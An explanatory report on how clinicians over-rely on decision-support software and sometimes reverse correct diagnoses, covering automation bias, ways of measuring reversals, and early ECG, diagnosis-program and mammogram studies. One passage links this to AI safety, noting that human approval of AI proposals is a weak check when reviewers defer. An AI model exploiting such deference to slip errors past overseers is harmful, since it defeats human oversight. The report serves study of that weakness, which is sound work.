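# Over-reliance on clinical decision support systems and the reversal of correct diagnoses

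## What is a clinical decision support system, and what counts as over-reliance on one?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. The advice may concern diagnosis or treatment, and ranges from one printed line on a heart tracing to a chatbot's list of likely diseases. These systems tend to improve clinicians' performance. They also make mistakes, and a clinician who has already reached the right answer sometimes abandons it for the system's wrong answer.

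For example, a general practitioner records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, from a patient with an irregular pulse. The doctor sees a small P wave, the bump that appears when the heart's upper chambers fire normally, before most of the beats and correctly concludes that a few extra beats explain the irregularity. Then the doctor notices that the machine has printed "atrial fibrillation" above the tracing, a condition in which the upper chambers quiver and the P waves vanish. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which make serious bleeding more likely. The doctor looks again, decides that the P waves were probably noise, and starts treatment for a disease the patient does not have.

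This doctor is hypothetical, but Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) reproduce a similar tracing in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. They reviewed 988 ECGs from primary care centres in southern Sweden, all of which the software had labelled as atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter. The label was wrong in 89. The patient's record contained the doctor's own interpretation in 77 of those cases, and doctors had corrected the software in 41 and accepted its error in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need, though none had a major bleed on record. Some of the doctors who accepted the error may have read the tracing correctly and then changed their minds, while others may never have formed a view before seeing the software's label. The 36 cases are therefore evidence that doctors accepted wrong readings, but they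 don't establish that any doctor reversed a correct diagnosis.

### The main kinds of system

Diagnosis programs take a patient's symptoms, signs and test results and return a list of possible diseases. The Leeds Abdominal Pain System went into hospital use in 1971, and researchers in the 1990s ran experiments with two later programs, Quick Medical Reference and Iliad. The clinician has to type in the findings, so they have usually examined the patient and formed some opinion before the list appears.

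ECG software is built into the recording machine, so getting an automatic reading takes almost no effort. A physician is supposed to confirm or edit the result. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared 159,630 automatic reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that physicians signed, and found that the wording had been changed in 31.3%. The share fell, unevenly, from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. The hospital adopted newer versions of the software over those years, so the fall may reflect better readings, but it could also have happened because physicians began to check less.

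Image-reading AI works on X-rays, scans and tissue slides. It may outline a suspicious area, assign a category, or estimate a quantity such as the share of tumour cells in a sample. For example, it can propose a mammogram's grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use. Most of these systems were trained on large sets of labelled images, and they often give the clinician a mark or a number with little reasoning to check.

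Prescribing alerts appear while a clinician is ordering a drug. The software checks the order against the patient's record and a stored set of rules, and warns of problems such as an allergy or an interaction with another medicine. The absence of a warning also works as advice, because the prescriber may take it to mean that the order is safe.

Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions in ordinary language, are the newest kind of clinical decision support system. A clinician can describe a case in a few sentences and get a diagnosis with an argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the worry that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

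### First answer, advice, final answer

A full consultation has three steps, however the advice arrives. The clinician forms a first answer, receives the advice, and gives a final answer. Psychologists who study advice call this a judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who makes the decision.

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, used these steps in an experiment. Twenty-six British general practitioners each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated cases, saw advice from a mock CDSS, and then kept or changed their prescriptions. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases, chosen at random. Across all 520 cases, the share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. Doctors changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases, and a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%. Goddard could count the latter, about 27 prescriptions, only because the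 experiment recorded what each doctor prescribed before and after seeing the advice.

A consultation is negative when a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice, and positive when a clinician switches from a wrong answer to a right one after correct advice. The table lists both with the other relevant outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
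| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation, a form of over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | The system's wrong answer | Over-reliance, but no reversal |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician catches the error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, whatever the psychological cause. It includes negative consultations, in which the clinician gives up a correct diagnosis, and also cases where the clinician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the system's different wrong diagnosis. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and keeping a wrong answer. Reducing one can increase the other. A doctor who ignored every automatic reading would never have a negative consultation, but would also gain nothing from the correct readings.

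Switches that correct an error do not necessarily outnumber those that introduce one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 560 assessments with the AI, they switched to its side of the 25% threshold 67 times. Twenty-nine of these switches were positive consultations, which corrected a wrong judgement, and 38 were negative consultations, which reversed a correct one. The rate of each depends on which cases one divides by.

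Whether a study detects over-reliance also depends on whether researchers record the diagnosis or the treatment decision. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports a trial in which 105 residents, doctors still in specialist training, read the same ECG after a short case description. Some saw a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the rest saw no computer reading. The false reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG. Yet 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow through blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not. Even among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia, the rates were 54% with the false reading and 25% without it. Comparing only the diagnoses would have missed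 this difference in treatment. The trial used a single ECG, so it does not establish how large the effect usually is.

### Automation bias and its origin in aviation

Over-reliance is a behavior of the clinician. One explanation for it is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. By the 1990s, airliner computers could calculate fuel-efficient routes, fly the aircraft and diagnose faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wanted to know how this affected pilots' own checking. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, already used the term "automation bias". In a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with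 computerised displays fly scenarios that contained opportunities for automation-related errors. They described the bias as using the computer's cues as a "heuristic replacement", or mental shortcut, in place of a watchful search through the evidence.

Medical authors most readily cite an experiment on students. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 volunteers use a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only the instruments. According to Goddard, people often followed the aid even when they knew it was not fully reliable and when other information contradicted it. The experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how strong it is in medicine, because students in a simple simulator differ greatly from physicians on a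 ward.

This work produced a distinction that the medical literature still uses. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the general practitioner prescribes an anticoagulant because the printout reads "atrial fibrillation". An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a prescriber overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Negative consultations are mostly commission errors. Omission errors are harder to catch in a before-and-after experiment because the clinician may never have stated a first answer to compare with the last.

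In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished three problems with automation in general: misuse (over-reliance on it), disuse (neglect of it) and abuse (applying it improperly in the first place). This report calls the first two over-reliance and under-reliance. When Goddard surveyed the field in 2012, most of the literature still concerned disuse. The usual complaint about medical computers had been that clinicians ignored them.

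Complacency is related to automation bias, and authors often conflate the two. It means monitoring a system less because one trusts it to work. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency appears when a person is doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. An anaesthetist who is busy with a drip and stops glancing at a monitor is complacent. A doctor who reads the automatic diagnosis and accepts it instead of reading the tracing shows automation bias. The two are harder to distinguish in omission errors, because a missed event can result from either. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

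Much of the medical literature uses "automation bias" for the reversals themselves. Goddard reports the 5.2% as a rate of automation bias, and *Stuck on Suggestions* does the same with its 38 negative consultations. But a count of reversals doesn't show why physicians changed their answers. A physician may weigh the advice carefully, find it persuasive and still be wrong. Medical Forum's *Man v Machine*, an article on ECG machines that report atrial fibrillation when P waves are plainly visible, suggests two other reasons a referring doctor might pass on the error. The doctor may not have tried to read the tracing, or may fear the legal consequences of disagreeing with the machine. Not trying to read the tracing fits the definition of automation bias well. Deferring to the machine out of legal fear is a calculated form of over-reliance, and training doctors to read ECGs better would do little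 to reduce it.

### The clinician as the safeguard

When these systems err, the clinician who makes the final decision is usually expected to catch the mistake, and United States law partly reflects this expectation. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, explains that in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that it meets four criteria. Software that analyses medical images or signals cannot qualify, so ECG readers and image-reading AI remain under device regulation. The fourth criterion, which FDA (2026) sets out in its guidance, is that the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it. The exemption therefore depends on the clinician's checking. According to CITI Program,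 which offers a course on the guidance, FDA warns of automation bias, especially in urgent settings, and software for time-critical decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because nobody has time for the review.

A check of this kind helps only when the software is wrong. In the Swedish study, a doctor who approved every automatic reading of atrial fibrillation would have been right 91% of the time but would have caught no errors. The actual doctors caught some, but they still let through at least 36 wrong readings out of 988. If the cases with missing records followed the same pattern as the rest, their review cut the error rate from 9% to a little over 4%. That reduction is worthwhile, but the phrase "the doctor decides" suggests a much more reliable check.

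One remedy is a second, more expert reader, and *Computer Interpreted Electrocardiograms*, a 2017 review, calls confirmation by an experienced ECG reader essential. Lindow and colleagues offer some support, as a cardiologist gave an opinion in nine of their cases and all nine ended with the right diagnosis. But Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors*, a teaching article, warns that cardiologists who review ECGs without being involved in the patient's care are more likely to accept the computer's reading, and are less accurate as a result. These findings are compatible because a cardiologist whom a colleague asks about a particular tracing has much more reason to look hard at it than one working through a queue of reports.

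*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether "they advise, clinicians decide" accurately describes how AI systems will function in hospitals. Its example is a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who is treating a patient with chest pain and is supposed to use a newly acquired AI system under the department's guideline. The decision is formally hers, but heavy workload, a complex task, lack of time and trust in the system all make automation bias more likely, and all four may well apply to her at once.

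Better software would reduce the number of errors that reach the prescriber, but it might also leave her less prepared for those that remain. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which makes clinicians even less able to notice when the system fails. An alert meant as an extra check can end up replacing the prescriber's own search for mistakes.

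People who work on AI safety take an interest in how clinicians use computer advice on prescriptions and ECGs because many plans for using AI in serious matters depend on a person who approves or rejects what the system proposes. Over-reliance weakens that person's judgement in the cases that call for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries, treats automation bias as a risk to human autonomy and draws on evidence from medical diagnosis. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, focuses mainly on national security and military operations. In those fields it can be hard to establish afterwards what the right decision would have been, let alone what the officer thought before the computer gave its advice. Medical researchers can choose cases with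 known answers and ask clinicians for their judgement both before and after they see the advice.

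## How is the reversal of a correct diagnosis measured?

To count reversals, a researcher has to know whether the clinician's first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right. Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong gives eight possible patterns. *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) calls them "reliance patterns", and *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) writes each one as three digits. For example, 100 is a negative consultation, in which the clinician's first answer is right but the advice and the final answer are wrong.

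| Pattern | First answer | Advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | Correct resistance |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | Right throughout |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong throughout, perhaps with a change of error |
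| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | A right answer dropped despite right advice |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | An error corrected despite wrong advice |

Patterns 100, 101, 011 and 010 are the most informative because the clinician and the system disagree. When they agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from the outcome. A clinician who starts with the right diagnosis, sees correct advice and keeps the diagnosis may have ignored the advice. Pattern 000 is also ambiguous in an open diagnosis, because the clinician may have switched from one wrong disease to another. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so there the clinician and the system must have made the same mistake.

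Researchers don't agree on what to call these patterns. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and found three competing sets of terms. In the oldest, over-reliance includes both 100 and 000, so it also counts people who were wrong before they saw any advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses the same word for 100 alone. Identical behaviour in two experiments can therefore produce very different rates of "over-reliance".

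Some experiments report only how often people agreed with the AI or changed their answers, regardless of who was right. In Goddard's prescribing experiment, the doctors changed 117 prescriptions, but 22 of those changes neither corrected an error nor introduced one.

### The rate per case and the rate per opportunity

The rate of introduced errors per case, h, is the product of three chances:

h = c × w × s

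Here c is the chance that the clinician is first right, w is the chance that the advice is wrong in those cases, and s is the chance that the clinician then switches to a wrong answer. The rate of corrected errors, g, has the same form:

g = (1 − c) × r × t

The clinician's first diagnosis is wrong with probability 1 − c. In those cases, the advice is right with probability r, and the clinician then takes it with probability t.

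The rate per case is h, and the rate per opportunity is s. A hospital needs h to estimate how many new errors a system will cause. Measuring how well clinicians resist bad advice requires s, because h can be tiny just because the system is rarely wrong. If patterns 110 and 001 are rare, accuracy changes by g − h. This difference weights all errors equally, although some medical errors are more serious than others.

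The quantity w is the system's error rate on the cases that the clinician diagnosed correctly, which is easy to confuse with its overall error rate. Suppose a clinician is right in 80 of 100 cases and the software is wrong in 10. If six of those 10 errors fall among the 20 cases the clinician also got wrong, the other four fall among the 80 the clinician got right, so w is 5% rather than 10%. A system that fails on the same cases as its users can reverse fewer of their correct diagnoses, but it also corrects fewer of their mistakes.

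### A worked example: 26 GPs and 520 prescriptions

Goddard's experiment tested prescribing, not diagnosis. Goddard told the GPs they could assume the diagnosis was correct and asked them to rate their confidence in each prescription. The decision support advice was right 364 times and wrong 156 times.

| Before advice | After advice | Prescriptions | Share of all 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
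| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

The GPs were right in 262 of 520 cases (50.4%) before the advice and in 303 (58.3%) afterwards. In 27 cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so the rate of introduced errors per case, h, was 5.2%. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one of these switches.

The rate per opportunity depends on how often a GP was first right and then saw wrong advice. Goddard does not report this count, so it has to be estimated. If wrong advice was as common among the 262 right first answers as it was overall (30%), about 79 of them were opportunities for a negative consultation. Goddard treats all 27 harmful switches as responses to wrong advice, so by this estimate the GPs gave up a right answer in 27 of about 79 opportunities, or roughly a third. Putting this rate back into the formula gives 0.504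 × 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.05.

The estimate of 79 is reasonable because Goddard attached wrong advice to three of the ten harder cases and three of the ten easier ones. But 26 GPs saw each of these six cases, and the cases may not have been typical. If 40% of the GPs' first answers to them were right, there were about 62 opportunities for reversal and the rate was 43%. If 60% were right, there were about 94 opportunities and the rate was 29%.

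Goddard also divides the 27 switches by all 156 cases of wrong advice, which gives 17.3%. In about half of those cases, the GP's first answer was already wrong, so the advice could not reverse a correct one. The same 27 switches can therefore be reported as 5%, 17% or, if those cases are excluded, about 34%, depending on the denominator.

The GPs took up good advice at a similar rate. They were first wrong in 258 cases, and if 70% of those came with right advice, they had about 181 chances to correct themselves and took 68, or 38%. Goddard instead tested whether the GPs could tell good advice from bad by looking at the 95 switches that turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Of these, 27 (28%) were harmful, close to the 30% expected if the GPs could not tell the difference. With so few switches, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to do so.

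Accuracy still rose, because the advice was right more often than the GPs were. If clinicians accept good and bad advice equally readily, so that s and t are the same, the formulas reduce to:

g − h = s × (accuracy of the advice − accuracy of the clinician)

Here the gap in accuracy was 19.6 percentage points. Multiplying it by an acceptance rate of about 36% gives a gain of 7 points, close to the actual gain of 7.9. Doctors like these would become more accurate with any system that is more accurate than they are, and less accurate with any system that is worse.

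Computer scientists report the same rates per opportunity under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives Schemmer and colleagues' standard definitions. Relative AI reliance is t, and relative self-reliance is 1 − s, the share of opportunities in which the person resists wrong advice. Goddard's GPs would score about 38% on the first and 66% on the second.

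Cabitza and colleagues measure automation bias with a logarithmic score that compares the number of 100s, where clinicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice, with the number of 101s, where they kept it. A score of zero means that the two were equally common, and a negative score means that clinicians kept their answer more often. The GPs in Goddard's study would have a negative score even though they abandoned about a third of the correct answers that the system contradicted, so a negative score is weak evidence that reversals are rare.

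### Which study designs can detect a reversal

The most direct design records a participant's diagnosis before and after the advice, in the same sitting. Goddard and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues used this design, as did 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a longer version with radiographers and radiography students. Participants judged each X-ray, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and later saw the AI's diagnosis. The researchers asked after the heatmap and again after the diagnosis whether participants wanted to change their mind.

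This design has two weaknesses. First, people may do better on a second attempt even without advice, because they have had longer to think. Goddard tried to prevent this by not letting the GPs reread the case after the advice appeared, although a GP in a surgery could have checked the details again. Second, asking for a first answer changes the task, because in practice a doctor reading an ECG may see the computer's opinion before forming their own. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it more firmly, in which case these experiments would understate how often advice misleads clinicians. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) tested whether the order matters by comparing veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's findings at the start with others who saw them only after making a provisional decision.

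Other researchers collect the two answers in separate sessions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists made their unaided estimates two weeks apart from the ones they made with the AI. The gap makes them less likely to remember and defend their earlier answers, but it also allows more random variation between the two. A pathologist who estimates 24% one week and 27% another has crossed the experiment's 25% threshold, and could easily have done so without any advice. The 38 negative consultations, about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, probably include some changes of this kind, and a second unaided reading would have made it possible to estimate how many.

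Because every pathologist in that experiment worked unaided first, practice could also have affected the second set of answers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that randomised the order to address this. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. To check whether memory of the cases explained the benefit, the researchers analysed the first readings alone and found a similar improvement. That check works for average accuracy but not for reversals, because a first reading has no earlier answer to compare it with.

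A study that compares separate groups without recording first answers cannot count reversals directly. Suppose one group sees right advice and gets 80% of cases right, while another sees wrong advice and gets 50%. The 30-point difference combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. A third group with no advice would help to separate the two. If that group scored 65%, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 points, so it turned at least 15% of cases from right to wrong. The true figure could be higher. If wrong advice turned 20% of cases from right to wrong but led clinicians to rethink and correct their answer in another 5%, the difference would still be 15 points.

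Goddard pooled several trials of this type and found that wrong advice from a CDSS raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with the risk for clinicians who had no such advice. This widely quoted figure is not the percentage of correct diagnoses that clinicians reversed.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a more informative comparison of this kind. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI system followed every conversation and produced diagnoses, but the doctors could see them in only some of the consultations. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first-listed diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden, after statistical adjustment.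 This 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Many of the doctors who agreed with a wrong suggestion would evidently have made the same mistake without seeing it. Even a larger trial of this design couldn't count reversals, because some of the doctors who followed the AI might otherwise have chosen a different wrong diagnosis.

Reversals are even harder to measure in ordinary practice. Goddard considered monitoring real prescribing systems, but nobody knew how often they gave wrong advice, so Goddard could not predict how many GP surgeries the study would need.

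### How the choice of cases distorts the rates

Experimenters usually include far more wrong advice than a working system would give, because otherwise they would have very few reversals to count. If Goddard's system had been wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, about 13 of the 520 prescriptions would have given the GPs an opportunity for a negative consultation.

The extra errors raise h directly. If the GPs had responded to advice the same way but the system had been wrong only 5% of the time, h would have fallen from 5.2% to about 0.9%, and g would have risen from 13.1% to nearly 18%. The rate per opportunity is a better guide to how clinicians would behave with a different system, but it can also change, because people notice how reliable a system is. Goddard chose 70% accuracy partly because an aviation study suggested that people become more vigilant when a system is less reliable than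 that. The AI in Rainey and colleagues' experiment was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and participants trusted it less at the end than at the beginning. Their wariness could have made reversals less frequent than they would be with a more accurate system.

Experimenters can also increase participants' trust in the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers then introduced errors in 12 of the next 40 cases. This design is useful for testing what happens when a trusted system fails, but it doesn't measure how often one would fail in practice.

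Goddard found no earlier healthcare study of the effect that stated how reliable its system was. Those studies reported negative consultations in 6% to 11% of cases, but we can't convert these figures into rates per opportunity without knowing how often each system was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes its own 7% as consistent with this range. But its AI made substantial errors on about half of the images, and the older programs may have been much more or much less accurate, so similar rates per case could come from clinicians who differ greatly in how readily they abandon a correct diagnosis.

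Hard cases make c smaller, so clinicians have fewer right answers to lose and more wrong ones to correct. This tends to increase g and make the system look more useful than it would be in routine work. Cusacovich and colleagues chose 40 hard cases and call their study a stress test. Goddard left out easy cases because the GPs might have spotted the bad advice at once and become suspicious of the rest. If Goddard's GPs had been right 90% of the time at first and everything else had stayed the same, h would have been about 9% and g under 3%, and the system would have lowered their accuracy.

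On easier cases, however, the software might also have done better, and the GPs would probably have been more confident. Among the GPs who changed any answers, initial confidence averaged 3.76 out of 6 for the prescriptions they changed and 4.5 for those they kept. Hard cases may therefore reduce c while increasing both w and s, so it isn't possible to say in general whether they make h too high or too low.

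### When the right answer is uncertain

All of these measures assume that the researcher knows the right answer. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) tested what happens when the right answer is in doubt. In the study, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis before and after seeing an AI's assessment. The researchers then scored the same decisions twice, first against the labels from the public dataset that supplied the images and then against the judgements of a new panel of one radiologist and two radiologists in training.

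Scored against the dataset's labels, the AI's opinion led the students to correct 184 wrong answers and abandon 59 right ones, a ratio of about three to one. The panel considered 23 images too borderline to call. On the remaining 27, scoring by the panel's judgements gave 61 corrections and 40 reversals, or about three to two. Most of the fall in the ratio came from leaving out the borderline images, since the original labels gave 68 corrections and 33 reversals on the same 27, or about two to one.

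The share of decisions in which students ended up agreeing with a wrong AI fell from 15.6% to 7.8%, while reversals rose from 2.3% of decisions to 2.9%. It is unclear which scoring was closer to the truth, because the panel's members often disagreed about the exact grade. The students had no medical training, so their rates are not evidence about clinicians, but studies of clinicians depend on reference answers in the same way.

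Goddard's experiment had a similar difficulty, because a prescription can be reasonable without being the best one. Some GPs named the correct drug but gave no dose. If the GP later added the correct dose, Goddard marked the first answer wrong, so that the change counted as an improvement. If the GP adopted a wrong dose from the system, Goddard marked the first answer right, so that the change counted as a negative consultation. Three clinical experts checked a sample of 20 answers, and agreement on the marking was 85%. The rule makes sense for tracking the direction of a change, but the same first prescription could count as right or wrong depending on what the GP did next, which would tend to raise both h and g.

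## What did studies of the first diagnostic programs, ECG readers and mammogram markers find?

The first evidence that computer advice can reverse correct diagnoses comes from studies conducted from the 1980s to the 2000s. Researchers tested programs that listed possible diseases, interpreted ECGs or marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Those programs' error rates are no guide to those of current systems, but researchers still compare new results with the early figures. Some of those figures apply more narrowly than people who quote them tend to assume.

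### Diagnosis programs

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and Wolf tested Iliad and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) between 1995 and 1998 at three American academic medical centres that had not helped build either program. They recruited 216 people, split equally among faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Half of each group used Iliad, which covered 920 diseases and estimated the probability of each one it suggested. The other half used QMR, which covered 623 diseases and rated their links to symptoms and test results on five-point scales.

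Each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each one, they wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses, consulted the program, and then wrote a second list. A list counted as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere on it.

The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 1,935 cases. The right disease was on the first list in 764 of them (39.5%) and on the second in 879 (45.4%). Participants added the right disease in 232 cases (12.0%) and dropped it in 117 (6.0%), so they lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained.

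The 6% is a rate across all cases. Participants had listed the right disease at first in 764 cases, and they dropped it in 15% of those. If all the losses followed wrong advice, the rate among cases with wrong advice would be higher still, because the programs must also have suggested the right disease in many of the 764. Friedman and colleagues' counts do not include how often that happened.

The scoring rule counted a correct diagnosis as lost only if the doctor removed the right disease from the list. A doctor who moved it from first place to last still counted as correct, although the patient might then have received the wrong treatment. The rule also counted a diagnosis as lost when a doctor had ranked the right disease fifth and then removed it, although that doctor might never have acted on it. A separate score for diagnostic quality rose only slightly, from 5.7 to 6.1. It rose more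 for students than for residents or faculty, and more for QMR users than for Iliad users.

No group thought about each case twice without using a program, so some of the changes in both directions may have had nothing to do with the programs. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses* that Friedman and colleagues' results did not explain why participants abandoned correct answers. The program could have misled them, or they could have overlooked or misunderstood accurate output.

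Berner and colleagues gave 70 internal medicine residents two to four hours of training on the diagnostic program QMR and two months of access to it, then asked them to diagnose four difficult written cases. QMR's database included the correct disease for every case, and a skilled user could get it into the top 20 suggestions. Each resident wrote a list of diagnoses, used QMR however they liked, revised the list, and saved the last QMR screen they had viewed. According to Goddard, residents changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 21 of the 272 usable cases, or 8%.

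The residents' changes were related to whether the right disease appeared among the first ten on the screen. Goddard describes this as evidence that doctors are more likely to follow wrong advice when it is prominent. That is a reasonable reading, because if the right disease is missing from the top ten, all ten are wrong. But Berner and colleagues tracked the position of the right disease. They could have tested the effect of prominence more directly by showing the same wrong suggestion near the top of the screen to some residents and further down to others.

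Their other main result was that residents who were already considering the right disease were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently. One likely reason is that the user decides which findings to enter, and a doctor who suspects a disease will probably enter the findings that point to it. This gives some protection against reversals, because the program is less often wrong when the doctor is right, but it also means that the doctors who most need help tend to get worse advice.

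The residents also held firmly to their first diagnoses, so they were not simply copying the program's suggestions. *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) reported an earlier experiment in which 108 physicians worked through sets of cases that differed in difficulty and in how useful QMR's information could be. The physicians did better on the cases for which QMR could supply better information.

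### ECG readers

In *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation* (1983), nine readers interpreted the ECGs of 180 patients whose true diagnoses were known from other evidence. Their average accuracy was 54% before they saw the computer's report and 62% afterwards. The computer was right in 76% of cases, so the readers would have scored higher by accepting every report. On average, they lost more accuracy by relying on the computer too little than by relying on it too much.

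*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) describes a randomised trial with 40 family physicians and general internists from clinics around Minneapolis and St Paul. Each doctor read ten short case descriptions with an ECG, and half also received the computer's reports. Doctors with the reports gave diagnoses that matched the patients' actual ones more often. The benefit was clearest in two cases with uncommon diagnoses that the reports mentioned.

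The doctors who had the reports were also more likely to agree with incorrect ones. They spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG, which is a benefit if the report is right but leaves less time to notice an error.

Tsai and colleagues found a similar result in 2003. According to Goddard, they had 30 physicians read ECGs with or without a computer interpretation, and the physicians agreed with a wrong interpretation more often when they could see it.

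Neither trial recorded each doctor's reading of the same ECG before and after the advice. *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) came closer. Fifteen junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties read 100 ECGs in three phases, first with no suggestion, then with a single suggestion that was deliberately wrong half the time, and finally with four suggestions, one of which was right.

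Suggestions raised the fellows' accuracy overall, but a single wrong suggestion reduced it substantially. The fellows' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right, so a supervisor could not have found the misled readings by looking for hesitant ones.

### How a count of changed diagnoses can miss harm

In Southern and Arnsten's trial, *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, a false computer reading of acute ischaemia raised recommendations for revascularisation from 10% to 30% without significantly changing how the residents interpreted the ECG. The internal medicine and emergency residents picked handouts from a concealed stack at teaching conferences.

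The false reading could have this effect because a diagnosis and a decision to treat require different degrees of certainty. Suppose a resident thinks that ischaemia is 60% likely and would recommend an invasive procedure only above 80%. The words "acute ischaemia" on the printout might raise the resident's estimate to 85%. The diagnosis stays the same, so the effect would not show up in a count of changed diagnoses, but the resident now recommends a procedure the patient doesn't need. The trial fits this explanation, because the false reading also had this effect among residents who had themselves diagnosed ischaemia.

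The false reading may also have changed some diagnoses. Judging by the counts Goddard later used, 28 of the 56 residents who saw it diagnosed ischaemia (50%), compared with 20 of the 49 who did not see it (41%). A trial of this size could not distinguish that gap from chance. The result is therefore stronger evidence that treatment decisions changed than that diagnoses stayed the same.

Any study that scores only which diseases doctors name can miss this kind of harm. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, for example, a program could have made a doctor much more confident in a wrong diagnosis already on the list without changing the count of negative consultations.

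### Mammogram markers

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms places marks, called prompts, on areas that might contain a cancer. The prompts are meant to keep the reader from overlooking something, not to help the reader decide whether a visible abnormality is dangerous. R2 ImageChecker, the system used in the main British experiments, marked about 90% of cancers in one early evaluation, but it also placed an average of about two marks per case, so readers had to dismiss most of its marks.

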